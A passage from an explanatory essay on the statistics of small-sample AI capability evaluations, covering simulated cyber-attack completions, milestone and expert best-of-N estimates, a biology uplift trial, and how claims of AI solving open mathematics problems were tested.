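where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding the even more lopsided deals gives 18.5%, and counting deals that favour the first version by as much doubles this to 37%. A difference this large would therefore arise more than a third of the time between two equally good versions. Against three completions, the newer version would have needed nine for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

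The versions may still differ in ability. If their true completion rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten attempts per version would find a significant difference only about one time in eight. An 80% chance of finding one would require nearly 50 attempts per version. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all completion rates equally likely gives a 90% probability that the newer version is better. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never completed.

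When a model succeeds only a few times, a single outcome can change a ranking. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, which ties the two models. Neither count is good evidence about which model is better.

One genuine completion shows that Mythos Preview could carry out the attack under AISI's conditions, because no system gets through 32 dependent steps by guessing. Those conditions were favourable, since the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

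### What the number of steps adds

AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three completions account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, still slightly more than the Opus 4.6 average. This is useful additional evidence, because three completions against none could easily be chance (Fisher's test gives p = 0.21).

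The step counts are less precise than they look. Ten attempts at 32 steps produce 320 entries, but a model that gets stuck at step 12 usually misses everything after it too, so each attempt effectively gives one data point, the step where it stopped. Three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached step 32 and the others averaged 18, so the standard deviation across its attempts must be about 7 steps or more. If Opus 4.6's attempts also had a standard deviation of 7, the 6-step gap between the models has a standard error of about 3 steps, which makes the gap borderline statistically significant.

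Steps can also differ greatly in difficulty, so a model that completes 22 steps on average is not necessarily two-thirds of the way to completing the attack. As with partial credit on arithmetic, the average is informative only if the early steps require the same skill as the late ones.

Step records are more helpful for explaining a zero. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the second network, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI points out that its failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment, a conclusion readers might have drawn from the total alone.

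### When a dozen attempts are enough

Small counts can still settle a comparison if the difference is extreme. On the harder test mentioned above, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance of such a split between equally good models would be about 0.3% by Fisher's exact test.

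The formula that gives an upper limit on the pass rate when every run fails also gives one on the failure rate when every run passes. GPT-6 Astra passed all eleven runs that it finished, which implies a completion rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, but counting it as a failure would lower the limit to 66%, so evaluators with few attempts should decide on such exclusions before they see the results.

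A larger problem is that a setup error gave the models more access to the network at the start of every run than AISI had intended. More runs from the same starting point would not remove this systematic error. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

### Multiplying the chances of the parts

When a system never completes a task, an evaluator can test the parts of the task separately. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of doing this for dangerous abilities, the milestone method and expert best-of-N. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both methods against tasks that models sometimes completed.

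The milestone method divides a task into stages that a system must pass in order. The evaluator starts the system at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier work already done, and measures how often it passes. The chance of completing the whole task is the product

P(task) = P(first stage) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Suppose Tarn has to combine the accounts of three firms. The job has four stages, and Tarn's chances of passing them, given success so far, are 60%, 50%, 20% and 10%, so the chance of completing the whole job is 0.6%. There is a 55% chance that a hundred complete attempts would all fail. A hundred tries at each stage would produce about 60, 50, 20 and 10 passes. Multiplying the four pass rates estimates the 0.6% with a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.77 points for a hundred complete attempts.

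Højmark and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. If p is the chance of completing the whole task and pᵢ the chance of passing stage i, then with N tries each the two variances are, to a close approximation,

complete attempts: p²(1/p − 1)/N

separate stages: p²[(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + …]/N.

To compare the two variances, we can write each 1/pᵢ as 1 + xᵢ, where xᵢ is never negative. Then 1/p is the product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…, which multiplies out to 1 plus all the xᵢ plus other terms that are never negative. The first variance is therefore at least as large as the second, and in Tarn's case it is about eleven times as large.

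### Why the estimates come out too low

An estimate can have low variance and still be wrong. Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ten tasks of two to eight stages each, mostly adapted from a benchmark for general assistants. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish and every stage 100 times separately.

When they counted a complete run as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order, the milestone method worked well. The measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. But people who worry about a dangerous task care about whether the system finishes it, not how. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was outside the interval on seven tasks. These are some of the results:

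| Task | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N | Measured rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 56% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 77% | 5.5% | 95% |
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 0.4% | 96% |

Two of the seven misses are by less than 2 points, which is within the sampling error of the measured rates. But it is hard to attribute the direction to sampling error, because the milestone estimate was below the measured rate on all ten tasks.

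The product covers only one route to the goal. A model may do the stages in a different order, skip one, or reach the answer in a way the evaluator didn't expect. If Tarn can also combine the accounts by a shortcut that works 3% of the time, its real success rate is about 3.6%, six times the milestone estimate. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, which should have favoured the method. They expect a larger error on open-ended work such as repairing a big program, where any of several faults could be fixed first.

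Outcomes within one attempt can also be linked. For example, Tarn might find a sound plan half the time and pass both stages of a task, and otherwise fail both. Starting the second stage from a prepared point makes Tarn plan again, so the method multiplies two separate 50% success rates and gives 25% instead of the true 50%.

### Counting an expert's help

For tasks where the model gets stuck, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. The model generates N possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and takes the first action that seems to make progress. If that is the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

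This approach can reveal behaviour that a model would rarely show without help, and it requires no fixed stages. It resembles importance sampling, a standard statistical method for studying rare events. The researcher samples from a process that produces the event more often, then corrects for this by weighting each result by its probability in the original process divided by its probability in the new one. For a step at which nearly every suggestion would work, the correct weight is close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2.

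The error grows with every step. On the repeated-doubling task, GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what the formula yields for eight steps at which the expert takes the first suggestion (1/2⁸). The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, even though Højmark and colleagues left out attempts that failed despite the expert's help, an omission that should have raised the estimates.

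No formula can convert these scores into success rates. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, halves the task's score but hardly changes the chance of success. After enough of these additions, the easy task's score falls to about that of a hard task, although a model still completes the easy one far more often.

In a safety test, an estimate that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high, because the evaluator may clear a system that has the ability. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting other rare-event methods, which engineers already use to estimate how often reliable equipment fails.

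### When every stage fails

The later paper *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) covers records with no successes at any stage. It shows that what such a record implies about a system that can keep trying after deployment depends on how much progress the system loses when it fails.

Their main example comes from Phuong and colleagues, who gave two early Gemini models ten tries at each of four stages of a task, and every try failed. If the four pass rates are equal, they can be at most 8.8%, because at that rate the probability of 40 failures is only 2.5%. Equal rates also give the largest product of the four rates that is consistent with those failures.

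Now suppose that every failure sends the system back to the start. To finish, it needs four passes in a row, which at 8.8% each has a chance of about 1 in 16,600. In a series of 169 tries there are 166 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of finishing is at most 166 in 16,600, or 1%. If the system instead keeps all the progress it has made, it needs only four passes anywhere in the series. Ten tries then give a 0.8% chance of finishing and eleven a 1.2% chance. The same 40 failures thus keep the risk below 1% for 169 tries in one case and for only 10 in the other. (A computer-assisted calculation extends the 169 to 185.)

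These limits are valid only if there is no alternative route and the system does no better in use than it did from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check either condition, and the rates measured by Højmark and colleagues suggest that the first often doesn't hold. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state both conditions openly, and their paper is most useful for showing an evaluator what else to find out, above all whether a failed attempt makes the system lose its progress.

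### A trial with nine successes

Similar problems arise when researchers test people who use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use leading language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

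Four people with AI access passed (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, so it provides little evidence either way.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). Detecting a doubling with 80% probability would have taken more than 300 people per group.

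The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It allows for differences between people and between tasks, and assumes that the effects of AI access on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

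Pooling reduced the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom from eleven to 3.5. The new interval makes it look unlikely that AI access greatly reduces success or increases it more than about 2.6-fold.

The estimate doesn't settle whether AI access helped. Its interval still includes 1, the ratio that would mean no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew that few people had succeeded, and a different reasonable choice might have given a somewhat different estimate, although the alternatives they tried gave broadly similar ones. The estimate also depends on assuming that the effects of AI access on different tasks are related. For the three core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, while the raw counts give 0.79. The difference arises because the model also uses successes on single tasks, so anyone who doubts that those are good evidence about completing the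 whole sequence has reason to doubt the 1.32.

The trial's step records point the same way as the pooled estimate. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the final completion of a task. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people appear throughout and anyone who drops out early is missing from every later step. AI access may therefore have helped people to start and to get further without helping many of them to finish, and it is unclear whether a longer trial would have turned that progress into completions. Since the models dated from mid-2025, even a clear result would be weak evidence about those available a year later.

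### False alarms and missed abilities

The usual significance test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% but sets no limit on the chance of missing a real effect. In the trial, the chance of missing a doubling of the odds was 64%. That may be acceptable in a study of a new teaching method, where nobody is harmed if a small benefit goes unnoticed for a few years. Anyone who treats "no significant difference" as a reason to release a model is accepting a risk that the test was not designed to control.

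Suppose an evaluator gives each system ten attempts at a dangerous task. A system without the ability passes 1% of the time through flaws in the test, and one with the ability passes 20% of the time. The evaluator has to decide how many passes should raise the alarm:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed abilities |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 pass in 10 | 9.6% | 11% |
| At least 2 passes in 10 | 0.4% | 38% |
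| At least 3 passes in 10 | 0.01% | 68% |
| 1 pass in 10, then at least 2 in 30 more | 0.3% | 12% |

If one system in ten has the ability, the first rule causes less expected harm than the second whenever a missed ability is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. For many dangerous tasks the ratio is probably much higher than three, because a false alarm might delay a harmless product by a month, while a missed ability might lead to serious attacks. The ratio is lower for advertising claims, where announcing an ability the product lacks may do more harm than failing to mention one it has.

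The last rule avoids most of this trade-off by treating a single pass as a reason to test further. It has about as few false alarms as the second rule and nearly as few misses as the first. It also requires little extra testing, because more than nine in ten of the systems without the ability never need the extra 30 attempts. An evaluator can run more attempts on a simulated network, but adding to an eight-week trial of 153 people is much harder. Researchers who plan such trials therefore need to decide beforehand on the smallest effect they must be able to detect, and recruit enough people to detect it even if success turns out to be rare.

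## How claims about AI in research mathematics came to be tested

In mathematics, people can often check a single success completely. If every step of a proof is valid, the theorem is true, however the prover found it, but researchers disagree about what a model shows when it passes a test about false beliefs. Mathematicians have still disputed some claims about AI in their field, because a correct proof doesn't show whether someone had already published it, how much people helped, or how many other problems the system failed to solve.

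### Ten solutions that already existed

Many of the claims concern questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these questions on a public website and marks the ones that are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open questions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

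For these ten problems, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Finding ten forgotten papers is good evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but almost no evidence that it could prove something new, because a system without that ability could have found the same papers.

Even real solutions from Bloom's list differ greatly in value. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI later built a test from the list with Bloom. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, they write that many of the Erdős problems AI systems have solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A count of solved problems gives these the same weight as problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

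### New proofs without a list of failures

New results followed in 2026, and one team also reported its failures. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that contributors to an open library had written by then in Lean, a language for mathematics whose software checks every step of a proof. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

Adamczewski and Bloom examined what those nine results had settled. The results covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four, which account for between 1% and 2% of the statements. The outcome for Problem 741, for example, was ambiguous because the answer depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

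The most famous results came without any such list. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a central question in discrete geometry. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said that Claude Fable 5 had been involved in finding it. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including answers to several Erdős problems.

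The ten August results were new, not solutions found in existing literature. Bloom himself called them "big news", SiliconANGLE reports, although none had been through peer review. He and Adamczewski call AI's solution of the unit distance conjecture and two other famous Erdős problems "a watershed moment".

Outsiders could not work out a success rate because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the developers had not disclosed which problems their systems had tried. If OpenAI's model had tried twelve problems to get the ten August results, its rate would be 83%. If it had tried a thousand, the rate would be 1%. The ten proofs would be equally good either way, but the rate matters to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt on her own problem.

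### What an announcement leaves out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao discussed the claim that AI can do research mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes the claim as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some tasks in some fields with some success rate. Two people can argue for a long time without noticing that they have filled in each "some" differently.

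Tao objects that most of the evidence does not come from controlled conditions, and names several things that announcements tend to omit. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his objections into four shortcomings and add the last one in this table:

| Shortcoming | What readers cannot tell | What a controlled test does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | How many problems the system failed to solve | Fixes the list in advance and reports every result |
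| Undisclosed cost | How many attempts and how much computing it took | Sets a published budget for each attempt |
| Human help | Whether a mathematician steered the search | Runs the system without people |
| Contamination | How much of the solution was already in the literature | Nothing, unless the evaluator also chooses suitable problems |
| No comparison across models | Whether an older or rival model could have done the same | Gives every model the same problems and conditions |

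Contamination is the exception because a model can reproduce a published proof as easily under a fixed budget and without help. To prevent this, evaluators commonly use either problems whose authors have proved the answer but not published it, or problems that nobody has solved. The first kind is certain to have a solution of a known length. The second tests directly whether AI can extend mathematics, but some of the problems may be hopeless, and Weil's ten show that a problem can be less open than it looks.

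With either choice, a model still draws on existing mathematics, since new proofs, including human ones, usually combine known techniques. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a more radical proposal by Peter Sarnak. He would give a theorem prover only an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, with no other data or existing theory, and see whether it could settle the question. That would remove nearly all contamination, but it would test something quite different from how mathematicians work.

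### How much OpenAI disclosed in October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them by a model that it had not released. This time there was a rough denominator. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. Their figures imply the following rates:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
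|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

None of these is quite the model's success rate. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the remaining 3,600 or so problems may include minor successes. Some published proofs were also wrong. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal for mathematics of this difficulty.

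OpenAI disclosed that it had tried roughly 4,000 problems, but it disclosed little about the failures. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. To find out which kinds of problem the model still can't solve, mathematicians would need the outcome and the number of attempts for every problem. The prompts matter too, because a prompt can contain anything from the bare question to a detailed plan for the proof.

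A Lean proof removes almost all doubt about the individual steps. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and as of 10 October nobody had done so for these results. A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a proof for a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the accompanying paper and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. If so, the theorem holds, but the Lean check does not verify the argument in the paper.

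OpenAI later announced results that outsiders could not check. In late October it said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, they can't confirm that the model did this even once.

### A random sample of conjectures

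Outside researchers can calculate a success rate if they choose the problems themselves, because they then know how many were attempted. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 200 recent mathematics preprints containing conjectures that an AI model had labelled as open, and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro, tried those that remained unresolved and could build on the earlier attempts.

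Together the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. New instances of the same models reviewed these 125 answers and accepted 84%, or about 105. The accepted answers amount to a success rate of just over half, at a median cost of less than $2 per attempt.

Random sampling removes reporting bias, but the check here is much weaker than Lean. No mathematician verified the answers, and a model may accept a mistake that it would make itself. Many of the counterexamples also seem irrelevant to what the conjecture was meant to claim. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex. When a conjecture fails in such a case, whoever posed it has usually just forgotten to exclude that case. Of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would routinely try.

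A counterexample like the trivial group refutes the statement as written in the paper but leaves the author's question open. Jenne and colleagues' count of 105 is therefore too high as a measure of mathematical questions settled, though nobody knows by how much. The agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved 2.5% of its statements, about a twentieth of Jenne and colleagues' rate, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the problems, models and checks were all different.

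### First Proof and the seven problems out of ten

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems whose authors have a short proof that has never appeared online. The first batch of ten, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. Anyone could try the problems for a week before the organizers released the solutions. There are no official scores because the organizers did not grade the answers, and they did not check how much people had helped the AI systems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Results for those problems are closer to pass@k than to a pass rate, although a person chose the best attempt and k is not known outside the company.

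For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected problems with proofs of up to eight pages and first tried them on several public models with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten problems that made it into the test. Two other candidates were dropped at this stage because of results already in the literature. The ten are therefore not a random sample of research questions and may be harder for AI than most.

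Each system had one attempt at the ten problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human input. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if the editors, using the referees' reports, rated it "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if a referee was so sure a mathematician in the field could fix it that the correction would need no review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fail for bad citations alone.

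The editors' decisions add up as follows:

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 (six) | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 (five) | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 (five) | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 (one) | $1,014 |

At least one of the four systems passed each of seven problems in this batch, which people often summarize as "7 of 10", but no single system passed seven. Getting all seven would mean paying about $9,100 for all four systems and having experts pick out the 17 passing solutions from the 39 submitted. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* instead reported the best system's result, as "six or seven". The result is uncertain because ProofCouncil submitted nothing on Problem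 6 after OpenAI's servers returned errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem.

The number of problems passed by at least one system can only grow as more systems are added, much as pass@k grows with more attempts. If the four systems' successes had been unrelated, that number would have been about nine out of ten. It was smaller because the systems tended to succeed on the same problems. Three of the four used the same main model, and Moonshot and ChatGPT passed the same five problems.

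The batch provides little evidence about which system is best. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both attempted nine problems. Their results differed on two, and ProofCouncil passed both. If two equally good systems differed on two problems, the same system would pass both half of the time. Even ProofCouncil's lead over Momus, five problems to none, could arise by chance 6% of the time, and a technical fault had corrupted some of the Momus runs.

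The solutions are more informative than the totals. On Problem 5, about a random partial differential equation, ProofCouncil found a correct proof by a route the problem's authors had not used, and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. On Problem 2, three systems passed by adapting a published proof of a closely related theorem. ProofCouncil reused the earlier paper's terminology and labels without citing it. Each solution counts as one pass, but the Problem 5 proof is much better evidence that a system can come up with new ideas.

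The time a problem took people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 7 took its authors a few hours, and all four systems solved it. But Problem 6 took its authors four to five months of serious work, and both systems that submitted a full solution were rated "essentially flawless". Problem 4 took its author about two weeks at a third of his working time, and every system failed. (ChatGPT cited a theorem that would have solved Problem 4 at once, but the paper it named contains no such theorem.) Ten problems are too few to establish a trend, but METR's time horizon would be hard to interpret if human working time predicted AI success this badly in general.

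### A third batch with new rules

The third batch, tested in early October 2026, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness score ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number correct for each system:

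| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The negative scores were meant to discourage wrong answers. If a correct solution earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and no answer scores 0, a system with a chance p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from submitting, which is positive only if p is above one half. Siege submitted five solutions, three of them correct. Under the second batch's rules it could have submitted all ten without risking a penalty, and might have passed one or two more with the same mathematical ability.

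First Proof (2026) stresses the failure of Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). On these ten problems, GPT-6 Astra beat Humanize 7–0, which would happen between equally good systems less than 2% of the time. But First Proof's conclusion that open-weight systems in general are far behind rests on one model in one harness. The harness might matter a lot, since MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra alone.

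First Proof also reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each answered two more problems correctly than in June. ProofCouncil's count seems to include Problem 6, since the editors passed only six of its solutions. The systems probably did improve, as the press release suggests, but this comparison is weak evidence of it. OpenAI's entry went from five correct to seven. Even if the two sets of problems had been equally hard, two models that each solve 60% of such problems would differ by two or more problems about half the time.

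There is also no way to tell whether the two sets were equally hard, because they share no problems and no system was run on both unchanged. ProofCouncil kept its name but got new models. The page limit for proofs also rose from eight to twelve, and the definition of a pass changed. Adding OpenAI's results together to get "12 of 20" would therefore combine results from two models, graded under different rules, on problems that may differ in difficulty. The organizers could link the two sets by running a system from June on the October problems, just as Epoch's index relies on models tested on several benchmarks.

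### Sixty-eight open problems under one budget

FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs in Lean, so it doesn't need referees. Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his website, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones, whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. The final list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. A model must prove or disprove a conjecture, and a separate program checks that the statement is the original one, that the model has assumed nothing extra, and that every step is valid.

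Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra would have scored three without a correction to its budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness charged it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and kept only the successes that cost at most $300, which removed a $405 disproof of Problem 1. The failures still count, because an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with the smaller one. The correction is imperfect because the model was shown the wrong balance while it worked and might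 have paced itself differently if it had been shown the right one.

Two successes in 68 is 2.9%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.8% to 10%. For a model that resolved none, the interval is 0% to 5%, so the two overlap considerably. Both intervals rest on the assumption that the conjectures are independent draws from a larger set of similar problems. However, Bloom chose them by hand, and seven concern Sidon sets, so one new idea might conceivably settle all seven.

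Comparing the models problem by problem does not show that one is better either. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both failed on 66 conjectures, and only Astra succeeded on the other two. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win either of these two, so the same model would win both with probability 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Even a 5–0 result would have a p-value of 6%, and it would take 6–0 to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

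The score also understates what the models can do in mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget writing it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard theorems missing from Lean's library. A model that scores 0% therefore produced no checked proof within the budget, but it may still have had good ideas.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again on the same problems, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup:

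| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These counts include the original attempts, whose success on the benchmark drew attention to Problems 74 and 126. Astra also succeeded in all five further attempts at Problem 74 and all three at Problem 126. Based on those further attempts alone, its success rate is, with 95% confidence, at least 55% on Problem 74 and 37% on Problem 126. Bloom and Adamczewski tentatively count three distinct arguments among the successes on each problem.

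All ten successes on these two problems cost less than $300, and every success on the other three cost more. Astra would therefore probably score about two again if Adamczewski and Bloom repeated the benchmark with the same budget. Nearly all the uncertainty here comes from which problems were on the list rather than from luck in the attempts.

The extra attempts also show how misleading a list of successes can be. The cheapest success on each of the five problems cost $317 on average. But Astra failed in 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved problem. Someone who saw only those five runs would underestimate the cost of a solution by a factor of about 140. OpenAI's October release gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If that average leaves out the failures,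 it is similarly uninformative about how much computing a new problem would take.

One proof that passes the check is enough to show that an AI system can resolve an open problem of real mathematical interest without help, because a system that lacks the ability has almost no chance of producing one. This conclusion does not depend on any of these intervals. Problem 126 goes back to a question that Erdős and Paul Turán studied in their first joint paper, and Astra proved more than Erdős had asked for. The scores, however, barely support ranking Astra above the other four models.

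Running another model five more times on Problems 74 and 126 would cost at most $3,000 and could provide better evidence for at least part of that ranking. Astra solved Problem 74 in all five of its further attempts. If the other model failed all five of its attempts on that problem, the chance of such a split between equally good models would be below 1%. This would show that Astra is better at Problem 74, but evaluators would need many more problems that at least one of the models can solve to show that Astra is better at open problems in general.
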